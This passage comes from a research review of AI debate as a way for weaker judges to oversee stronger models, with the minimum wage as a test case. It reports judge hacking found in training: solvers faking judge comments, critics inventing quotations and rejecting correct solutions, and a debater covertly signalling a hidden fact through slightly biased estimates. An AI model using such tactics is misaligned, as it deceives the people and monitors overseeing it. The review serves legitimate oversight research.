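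Barnes and Christiano conclude that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. In the mathematical version, limiting the debaters' computing power shrinks the set of problems debate can reliably settle from NEXP to MA. MA is roughly the set of problems for which a debater can write out a complete proof that a practical algorithm, using random choices, can check. They had hoped debate would work even for arguments far too long to write out, but they call that hope "overly optimistic".

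Their evidence shows that the trick is possible, but not how often it would work. The team had given up statistical comparisons so it could find and fix failures faster. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring example, he could multiply two large primes and ask her whether the product has a factor below *X*. He would know the answer because he chose the primes. If she can't work it out, the judge has little reason to trust her claim about RSA-2048. The post discusses cases where this works and others where it fails.

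### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out her entire argument, but some arguments are too long for that. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which still splits the argument into claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the mistake. Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

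1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her argument into sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice chooses one sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks that sub-claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats.
4. When the claim is small enough, a human judges whether it is true.

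Alice's reward in the last round depends on how far Bob was from the human's answer. If he gave the claim a 70% chance and the human says it is true, his estimate was 0.3 too low. Alice gains 0.3 if she said "too low" and loses 0.3 if she said "too high". Bob's reward is the negative of hers.

Smaller rewards in the earlier rounds depend on whether Bob's estimates agree with each other. He might, for example, call a claim unlikely and then give high probabilities to all the sub-claims that would establish it. Alice gains if she correctly predicts the direction of the inconsistency. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in an error more than recovers her earlier losses. She also receives a small reward at the start based on how well Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

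Suppose Alice tries her argument with 1,000 sub-claims, one of which is false. Bob doesn't know which, so he gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says his estimate is too low. In 999 cases the claim is true and she gains 0.001, but in the remaining case she loses 0.999. On average she gains nothing, and the same is true if she says "too high". If she could tell which claim was false, Bob should be able to tell too, because he is a similar model with somewhat more computing power, and he would give that claim a low probability.

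Bob can call every sub-claim probable and still reject the conclusion, because the full protocol lets each of his estimates depend on whether the earlier claims are true. With 1,000 sub-claims, for example, he can say that the last must be false if the first 999 are true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when Alice lies in this game, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to zero, even if nobody can find the flaw in her argument. They also prove that when she tells the truth, she can guarantee herself a minimum reward whatever Bob does, provided that she knows the correct answer to every sub-claim and her argument is stable. If these conditions hold for nearly all questions, and Alice chooses her best strategy given that Bob will respond to it, she answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 4*ε*, where *ε* is the size of the errors in Bob's estimates that the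 argument has to tolerate. If *ε* is 0.01, she is right more than 96% of the time.

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its sub-claims cause an even smaller error in the probability of its conclusion. More precisely, if the estimated probability of each sub-claim changes by less than *ε*, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than *ρε*, where *ρ* is less than 1.

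For example, suppose a conclusion rests on eleven independent claims, all true, and Bob gives each a 90% chance instead of 100%. If all eleven have to be true, the probability of the conclusion falls to 31%. If only a majority have to be true, it stays at 99.97%. Bob can therefore reject a true conclusion by making a small error about each claim in the first case, but not in the second. Because each error is small, Alice has little to gain by challenging him.

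A true but unstable argument may therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this limits the protocol's usefulness but not its safety, because debaters still don't benefit from lying. They also show how to make an argument stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote among many independent pieces of evidence. But if Alice uses this method, safety depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check.

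### What training has shown so far

The proof shows that a good strategy exists for Bob but not how to train a model to use it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the strategy with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. The strategy might also require a very large amount of computation. Their upper bound includes the factor 2<sup>2*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is about a million for ten sub-claims and about 10<sup>30</sup> for fifty.

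Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play the game. They used two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is very small by current standards. The models worked on multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger language models stood in for the human judge. The estimator learned to match the judge models' verdicts, while the prover earned rewards for finding sub-claims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

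Guan and Hou report that the training failed. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or ended up exchanging messages that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's equilibrium and what models can learn from this kind of training, and say the models' small size isn't the whole explanation.

Their experiment doesn't rule that explanation out. Even without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the task may have been too hard for it. They also trained it to make accurate estimates instead of giving it the reward the theory specifies. And because anyone who read the passage could answer the questions, the experiment provides little evidence about arguments whose flaw nobody can find. It remains unclear whether stronger models could learn the protocol, or whether it would then protect a judge from such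 arguments.

### Would evidence about the minimum wage be stable enough?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their results for formal problems, so applying them to politics requires inference. The effect of minimum wages on employment is a good test case. Payroll records can show how many jobs a region had before and after its minimum wage rose, but not how many it would have had otherwise. To estimate that, economists compare the region with places where the minimum didn't rise, or compare affected workers with unaffected ones. People can reasonably dispute each comparison.

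The case for either answer therefore rests on many studies, none of them decisive, so it might seem stable. Researchers who combine studies often leave out one at a time to see whether the overall result changes, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this as an example of the robustness they want.

Suppose that 35 of 60 minimum-wage studies find no loss of jobs and 25 find a loss. Leaving out any one study doesn't change the majority. But suppose also that 12 of the 35 used the same method to choose comparison regions, and that this method hid real losses. Correcting it would change all 12 results, so 37 studies would find a loss and 23 would not. Minimum-wage studies can share employment surveys, statistical methods and the wage rises they examine, so an error in one may well be present in others.

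Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, including Irving, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that existing methods of scalable oversight, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence. They are writing about AI systems that research whether the next AI system is safe, not about politics. They imagine ten papers that all suggest it is safe but share an assumption about how such systems behave. Ten independent papers would together be strong evidence, but these may all be wrong if the shared assumption is wrong.

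The same reasoning applies to the minimum wage. Suppose ten studies find no loss of jobs, and each was twice as likely to find this if there really was no loss as if there was one. A judge who starts at even odds and treats the studies as independent will reach odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9% confidence, that no jobs were lost. If the studies overlap so much that they amount to a single study, the odds should be only 2 to 1, or 67%. The judge can be badly overconfident even though every study accurately reports what it found.

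In that case, Bob won't find a false claim in any of the ten studies. Alice's error is combining them as if they were independent, so he has to challenge that assumption. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this is hard to check, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Checking every pair is therefore not enough, and 60 studies already make 1,770 pairs. Alice could rely on a few key studies instead, but the judge would then have to trust her selection.

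In prover-estimator debate, Bob can express correlation by making his estimate for one study depend on whether an earlier one was right. But the judge doesn't learn from this how strongly the studies are related, and experts may disagree about that too. If the judge wrongly accepts that the studies are independent, a false conclusion can appear to have stable support. So on questions like this one, there is a risk that a false argument will win, as well as a risk that a true one will lose.

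The wording of the question also matters. If raising the minimum wage had almost no effect on employment, small changes in the estimates could reverse the answer to "Did employment fall?" The same studies might give a stable answer to "Did employment fall by more than 5%?" The second question suits debate better, though answering it may not satisfy people who disagree about the first. Other political facts, such as how much a government spent on a programme, are easier to debate because they depend mainly on records that people can check.

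Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI systems on sets of correlated events whose outcomes researchers already know. They also suggest trying new oversight protocols on questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, to see whether the protocols help non-experts combine related evidence correctly.

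## What have experiments with known answers found?

Results have varied widely in experiments on non-political questions with settled answers. Debate has helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked but could check once shown it.

### Debates about a hidden story

Before 2025, researchers mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. They hid the text from the judge so that the debaters would know more than the judge did.

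The first experiments found that debate didn't help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a text to write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole text were no more accurate after reading both arguments, although well-chosen extracts from the text did help them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues let each side reply to the other, but this didn't help either.

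Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer exchanges and more practised debaters. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story, and the software verified the quotations. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop, with a small scoring penalty for each extra round.

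Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The debate result corresponds to a truth advantage of 68 percentage points. Some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%.

Judges did better in debates than in consultancies even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% by the end of a debate and 5.8% by the end of a consultancy. A dishonest consultant could quote at length and leave out the passage that mattered, and the judge had no way of knowing that it existed. In a debate, the opponent could quote that passage. Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

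In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round. Some errors had more than one cause. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters and more patient judges to prevent many of these errors. But better debaters would also be better at lying, and this experiment can't show which improvement would matter more. Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure of their answer in a debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

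Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, replaced the human debaters. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. Judges could also usually reject its wrong answers without hearing an opponent, which left debate little to add. They were right in 87% of the consultancies where GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of those where it argued for the right one.

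In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made AI debaters more persuasive by having a model generate several arguments and using the one that a judge model found most convincing. Compared with judges answering without help, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, as we would expect if persuasive skill helps the honest side more.

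Training changes a debater more than choosing the best of several arguments does. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained debaters, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael had models debate copies of themselves about stories the judge could not read, then trained them on the results. The AI judge became more accurate as the debaters learned to win. The researchers found no such improvement when they trained a lone consultant to persuade the judge.

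The choice of judge can distort comparisons between debate and consultancy. In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the AI judge in one earlier study accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If half the consultants are wrong, that judge can't be right in more than 60% of consultancies, so debate easily outperforms consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues used a judge whose stated confidence matched its accuracy better, and still found an improvement.

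### When the judge can see everything

An AI system may know more than its supervisor because it has read something the supervisor hasn't. It may also reason better about material they can both see. Hiding a story from the judge reproduces only the first advantage.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on hidden-text questions and on problems in mathematics, coding and logic that the judge could read in full. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the experimenters assigned the consultant's side at random. It also beat a judge working alone on the hidden-text questions, but results were mixed on the other problems. Elasky and colleagues note that Khan's team also found a smaller advantage when the judge could see the passage, which suggests that part of debate's benefit came from finding evidence for the judge.

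Later experiments examined what affects the results when nothing is hidden. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how results change as models improve. The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, and compared both with its general ability. In the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players, a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games for every one lost.

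On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating a judge. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern on QuALITY and a set of logic problems. On a set of yes-or-no questions, ability made little difference in either role. They find the overall pattern promising because it suggests that a capable judge could cope with very persuasive debaters.

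"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how well debate would work in a chain of supervision, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. If the strongest model is 400 Elo points above the first in general ability, debate would succeed an estimated 51.7% of the time, compared with 10.0% for a game in which one model hides malicious code and another looks for it. The estimates ignore the possibility that some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true, which would be risky in politics.

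Elasky and colleagues tested more recent models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids. The judge, a weaker model, saw the problem, the proposed solution and the critic's view of it. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
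|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The score gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions.

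The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones in the three pairings where debate helped, but not in the other two. The debaters were better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B and found that it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The judges in the three successful pairings nearly always checked for themselves, with or without a critic.

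The critic could point to something specific for judges to check, such as an input that made the program fail or a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule. Having a critic mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points in the successful pairings. The critic's first message produced the whole gain, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. In a post about the same work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they say debate helps once the judge passes a certain level of ability. A critic from another company's model family might also notice different errors, a possibility raised in the discussion below the post.

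In the same discussion, a reader objected that this set-up is closer to an elaborate grading system than to debate, and the researchers conceded that it isn't adversarial. The critic is free to agree, and both sides can win. The experiment shows that a second opinion from a better checker is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether the true answer wins when an opponent is determined to argue against it.

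### Training against a judge

Training is a harder test because it can reward judge hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, with no opponent to challenge their answers, and rewarded them according to how confidently a fixed judge model accepted those answers. In one case, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

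The answers that fooled the judges were often ordinary-looking mistakes. The strongest of Wang's main judges accepted an answer in which the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Kenton and colleagues had suggested that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang found that judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end. The strongest of the main judges still came to accept about half of the wrong answers, and the other judges accepted at least three-quarters.

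What determines how quickly a judge is fooled is less clear. In two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over the model it supervised was fooled sooner, which contradicts the idea that a larger lead delays this. But Wang had only 12 pairings of model and judge, too few to tell whether the lead or something else determines the speed. In all but one pairing, the judge was at least as large as the model, whereas scalable oversight mainly concerns weaker judges.

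An opponent could reduce judge hacking by pointing out wrong answers, but it can also learn to exploit the judge. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as both solver and critic on competition mathematics, with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. With a critic, the solver became more accurate than when the judge worked without one, but less accurate than when the researchers rewarded it using the known answers.

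Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it first said the solution appeared correct, then called it incorrect in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The solver could still improve because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. The solver would lose most debates but win four times as often when it is right as when it is wrong. A reader could hardly rely on verdicts that reject four in five correct solutions, but those verdicts would still push the solver towards correct answers. Wells and colleagues report only one training run for each set-up, and say they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a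 critic.

In the Google DeepMind experiment published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in a leading American school competition. They trained a Gemini model against a weaker judge that could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself.

| How the solver was rewarded | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| By a judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| By a judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
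| By comparison with the known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between using a judge alone and using the known answers, a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the later finding that accuracy fell as training continued without a critic, but stayed near its peak with one. This matters for questions with no answer key, because nobody would know when to stop training.

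Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments that seemed to come from the judge or from an opponent. By 60% of the way through training, almost every response had them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to add such comments, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

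This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to hack the judge unless designers restrict them. But a short limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

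The limit didn't make the critic honest either. In some runs, the researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it more when the judge rejected them. By late in training, it rarely confirmed that a solution was correct and instead complained about skipped steps or ambiguities in the question. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy close to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

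Another of their experiments separated finding an error from convincing the judge of it. The researchers used the known answers to train a critic. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to change.

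It's also uncertain whether the critic needs training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but favouring the most effective critiques barely improved accuracy further.

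Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary experiments, where a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no more useful than no critic. The two results may not conflict, because full training can produce tricks that would rarely appear among 50 samples. Gould and colleagues also used only 28 problems in their main experiments and say their method could have missed a small benefit.

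### What would take the place of the hidden story in politics?

The hidden story in the early experiments contained the answer, both debaters could read it, and nobody disputed its authority. The judge could trust a certified quotation without reading anything else, so one quoted sentence could expose a lie.

The judge of a political dispute can often read the same material as the debaters, but is unlikely to read all 60 studies of the minimum wage. An unread study works much like the stories hidden from Michael's judges. If Alice claims that a study found no loss of jobs, Bob can quote the table that reports a loss. The judge needs to see only that table, just as Michael's judges needed to see only a small part of each story.

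A quotation from a study proves less than a quotation from a story, though. A story's text determines what happens in it, so a quotation can prove that a character left the room. A quotation from a study can prove only what the researchers reported, such as a loss of 500 jobs in a region. Alice can accept that the quotation is genuine and still argue that the researchers compared the region with the wrong places.

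The hidden story therefore has a different counterpart depending on what the debaters disagree about:

| Disputed claim | What a debater could show the judge | Most similar experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One study reported a loss of jobs | The relevant sentence or table | Hidden stories |
| Most of the 60 studies reported a loss | A list of results, with quotations for any disputed entry | Hidden stories, but with far more text |
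| A study compared the region with suitable places | A second analysis, with reasons for preferring it | Code and logic, but with no decisive test |
| The wage rise was fair | Facts or arguments that the judge hadn't considered | None of these experiments |

Debate has the best experimental support for claims like the first one, about what studies reported. But settling those claims won't resolve a dispute between political opponents who already agree on them.

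The third claim depends more on expertise than on access to information. An economist may be much better than the judge at recognising a bad comparison, which would meet one of the conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified. But the judge must also be able to check the economist's objection. A programmer can check a reported bug by running the code on the input that is supposed to break it. A second analysis of employment data would show whether the economist calculated correctly, but not whether the new comparison was more suitable than the old one. For that, the judge would have to rely on experts, who may disagree.

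Even a quotation helps only if the judge trusts its source. Everyone in the QuALITY experiments accepted the story, but some people distrust official statistics or researchers with known political views. Michael's judges also had no stake in the answer. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues say they did not test ideologically charged questions or judges with strong existing views. Kenton and colleagues likewise warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when a question has no objective answer.

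Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic recognises correct answers better than the judge does. On a contested question, people would dispute the answer key for that check. Researchers could instead use related questions whose answers will be known later, such as what next year's employment figures will be. Success on those would be some evidence that the critic understands the subject, but it wouldn't show that the critic is right about why the figures changed.

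## Can a debater win by style or by choosing which truths to tell?

A debater can mislead a judge without saying anything false. The debater's wording can make a weak case sound strong, and true facts can leave a false impression when others are left out. The opponent has to explain what is wrong with the argument or supply what is missing. Quoting the source won't expose either tactic, since nothing in it contradicts the debater.

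### Persuasive style in detective stories

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of style with debates about four short detective stories. The judge reads only the debate, not the story, and the debaters may not invent facts. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The thief is a guest called Fiona, whose pointed heels leave dents in thick carpet. A debater who wants to blame the innocent Colonel Barrow can truthfully say that his baggy suit has large pockets.

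Each debate has six turns. Both debaters retell the story, then both make an accusation, and then both answer the other side. Language models wrote a plain version of every debate. A model then rewrote one side's accusation and answer in a manipulative style and left the other side's turns unchanged.

| Style | What the debater did | Shift in verdicts towards that debater |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early piece of evidence as the standard for judging the rest | 9.2 points |
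| Fallacies | Relied on a faulty inference, such as treating two explanations as the only possible ones | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 points |
| Length | Added another reason, with supporting facts | 11.1 points |

The researchers applied each style to the true side and to the false side, in two versions for each story. This made 64 manipulated debates, in addition to the four plain ones. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit.

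On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used a manipulative style (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself. Only about 75 people judged each one, so the experiment can't show which styles work, or whether some work better than others.

Being right helped the debaters less than style did. The accuracy figures imply that judges chose correctly about 51.5% of the time, in both plain and manipulated debates. They therefore chose the right answer about three percentage points more often than the wrong one, a gap that a sample of this size can't distinguish from zero. Rewarding debaters in training according to verdicts like these would teach them the style more than accuracy. However, the researchers had made the task hard by choosing, as the wrong answer in each story, the innocent suspect whom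 readers had most often thought guilty.

The length result is also weaker evidence against debate than it seems, because the longer argument contained a second reason and more facts. A judge who found it more convincing wasn't necessarily making a mistake. This differs from the training runs in which critics won by writing longer and longer objections.

After giving their verdicts, only 30% of the judges who had read a manipulated debate correctly named the side using a manipulative style. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the style may have protected them, but judges who had already rejected a side may also have been readier to call it biased. Judges reported biased arguments almost as often in plain debates (49%) as in manipulated ones (55%).

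Attention to physical evidence looked more promising. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict, such as the heel marks, were right. Of the 16 who gave other reasons, many of whom focused on the colonel's pockets, only 4 were right. But this pattern isn't general, because in a story about a missing football player, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

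### An opponent who never objected

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and changed none the other way. Otherwise, they generated it again. The 8.6 points is therefore an estimate for tactics that had already worked on at least one judge, and jargon or length in general may have a smaller effect. Training would also select tactics that work, but it would select those that work on the judge who sets the reward, and it could try far more of them.

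A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the manipulation. The opponent's turns came from the plain debate, so they answered the accusation but not the style. In a real debate, Bob could name a third explanation if Alice treated two as the only ones, or use ordinary words to restate a simple fact she had described in forensic language. Debate depends on these objections. The experiment therefore shows that a judge who hears both sides can still respond to style, but not how much of the effect would remain after a good reply.

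### If both debaters used the same style

In training, both debaters would learn whatever helps them win, but their efforts may not cancel out. Two equally effective styles would cancel exactly if a style helped either speaker equally. Liu and colleagues assumed this in their statistical model, but their raw figures don't clearly fit the assumption, and they never manipulated both sides at once.

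| Who used a manipulative style | Judges who chose the first speaker |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.8% |
| The first speaker | 66.9% |
| The second speaker | 49.7% |

The 8.6-point estimate is half the difference between the last two rows. But compared with the plain debates, manipulation seems to have helped only second speakers. This may be chance, since only 72 people judged a plain debate.

Style can reduce the true side's advantage even if neither side has a better style on average. Suppose judges pick the true side in 75% of plain debates. Then both debaters become equally good stylists, and judges decide 40% of debates on style alone, which favours each side half the time. Judges are still right in 75% of the remaining debates, so their accuracy across all debates falls to 65%, and the true side's lead over the false side falls from 50 percentage points to 30.

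Some tactics may also suit one side better. A false choice between two explanations most helps a debater whose evidence can't rule out other explanations, and that will more often be the debater with the wrong answer. Any advantage from speaking order goes to only one side. Judges of the detective debates were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the stories in which that debater spoke first were always the same two, and they may have been easier. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports instead that the second debater has an advantage.

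Research on political framing gives some support to the idea that opposing frames cancel out. Framing an issue means presenting it so that certain considerations stand out, as when one politician describes a minimum wage as fair pay and another as a burden on small firms. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments and found that framing had medium-sized effects on people's political attitudes and emotions, but only small effects in more realistic studies where frames competed.

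Competition between frames can favour the stronger ones, though. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) examines which political frames survive when AI systems pass texts on to one another. Strong and weak frames survived about equally well when each appeared alone, but the strong ones did substantially better when several appeared in the same text. The paper compares this to Chong and Druckman's earlier finding that strong frames dominate weak ones in people's minds when the two compete. The more accurate side doesn't always have the stronger frame. If one answer to a political question has a better slogan, giving both debaters equal skill won't remove that advantage.

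Debate can help judges even when both sides use rhetoric. Carro and colleagues told both debaters to use "persuasive rhetoric" as well as logical reasoning, and their human judges still became more accurate.

### Winning honestly with another aim

A debater may also use a debate to influence what the judge thinks about another matter. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but she also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Several arguments would prove that the bridge is unsafe, so she picks the one that also suggests poor maintenance. She wins with a correct answer and accurate claims, and the judge forms an opinion about maintenance that nobody has debated.

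Holland and colleagues call winning the debate Alice's task objective, and what she wants to convey about maintenance her latent objective. She maximises Φ + λΨ while keeping her chance of winning above some acceptable level. Here Φ measures success at the task, Ψ measures success at the latent objective, and λ is the weight she gives to the latent objective. She can pursue the latent objective whenever several arguments would win but differ in what else they convey.

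Bob's reward depends on whether the judge thinks the bridge is unsafe, so he has little reason to explain that well-maintained bridges can develop the same cracks. An opponent has an incentive to correct a misleading argument only when the correction could affect the judge's answer to the question that decides the debate.

Holland and colleagues work out the trade-off for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice predicts the probability of each human answer and Bob can challenge her predictions. The judge has to tolerate small errors because Alice estimates the probabilities from samples. She can use that tolerance to signal whether the hidden fact is true, raising every probability by a small amount, Δ, if it is and lowering every probability by Δ if it is not. No single prediction is wrong enough for Bob to win a challenge, but a pattern builds up in the transcript.

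The transcript's information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until there is nothing left to reveal. A larger Δ reveals more at each step, but if Δ is too large, Bob catches her. The proof that she wins about as often as an honest debater covers Δ below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is at least 150 and sets how accurate each prediction must be. Δ is therefore below 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* doesn't reach one until *T* is nearly six million. The theorem is about enormous computations, and this particular trick would reveal almost nothing in a debate of six turns.

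The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over the last *W* steps, which requires extra checking by the judge. A steady lean shows up in this average because an honest debater's sampling errors go in both directions and mostly cancel. With this check, an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater who leans by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins less than 1% of the time. The window has to be longer than 256 steps to catch any lean that was previously sure to escape, and halving the size of lean that can escape requires a window four times as long.

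Holland and colleagues ran no experiments. Their theorem measures how much the transcript reveals about the hidden fact, not whether the judge notices what it reveals or comes to believe something false. It also concerns slightly altered probabilities, whereas Alice's case about the bridge depended on choosing which true evidence to present.

An example in the paper's appendix is closer to choosing which truths to tell. A program has to find any one marked entry in a long list, and three-quarters of the marked entries are in the same half. Any marked entry is a correct answer, but the half it comes from is also a clue to where most of the others are. A program that can choose where to look can therefore use that choice to send a message. If the rules leave the choice open, the averaging check has no honest figure to compare the program's choice with.

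### True facts that suggest too much

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lying with Truths* that a selection of individually true statements can lead language models to a false conclusion. The experiments did not test human readers or include an opposing debater.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of posts about a siege in a Sydney café. The posts mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people. A model concluded that there were 13 hostages, though this wasn't in any of the posts. Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted unsupported claims of this kind more than 65% of the time. Some of the claims may have been true, but the posts didn't establish them.

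Adding more readers didn't solve the problem. Acceptance stayed above 50% when the researchers took a majority vote among five runs of a model or asked another model to review the reasoning. Discussion among AI judges may make the problem worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that the judge with the most forceful style can win over the others, and that they may organise the discussion around whichever argument was made early and repeated often.

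In a debate, Bob could have said that nothing connected the number 13 to the hostages. He would need no new facts to make this objection, only a judge who can see that a step is missing. Some evidence suggests that such a warning helps. The later paper describes a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports a claim. Giving the monitor's assessment to the models made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. But unlike the monitor, Bob has an incentive to call a link unsupported even when the evidence establishes it, so the judge still has to check his objection.

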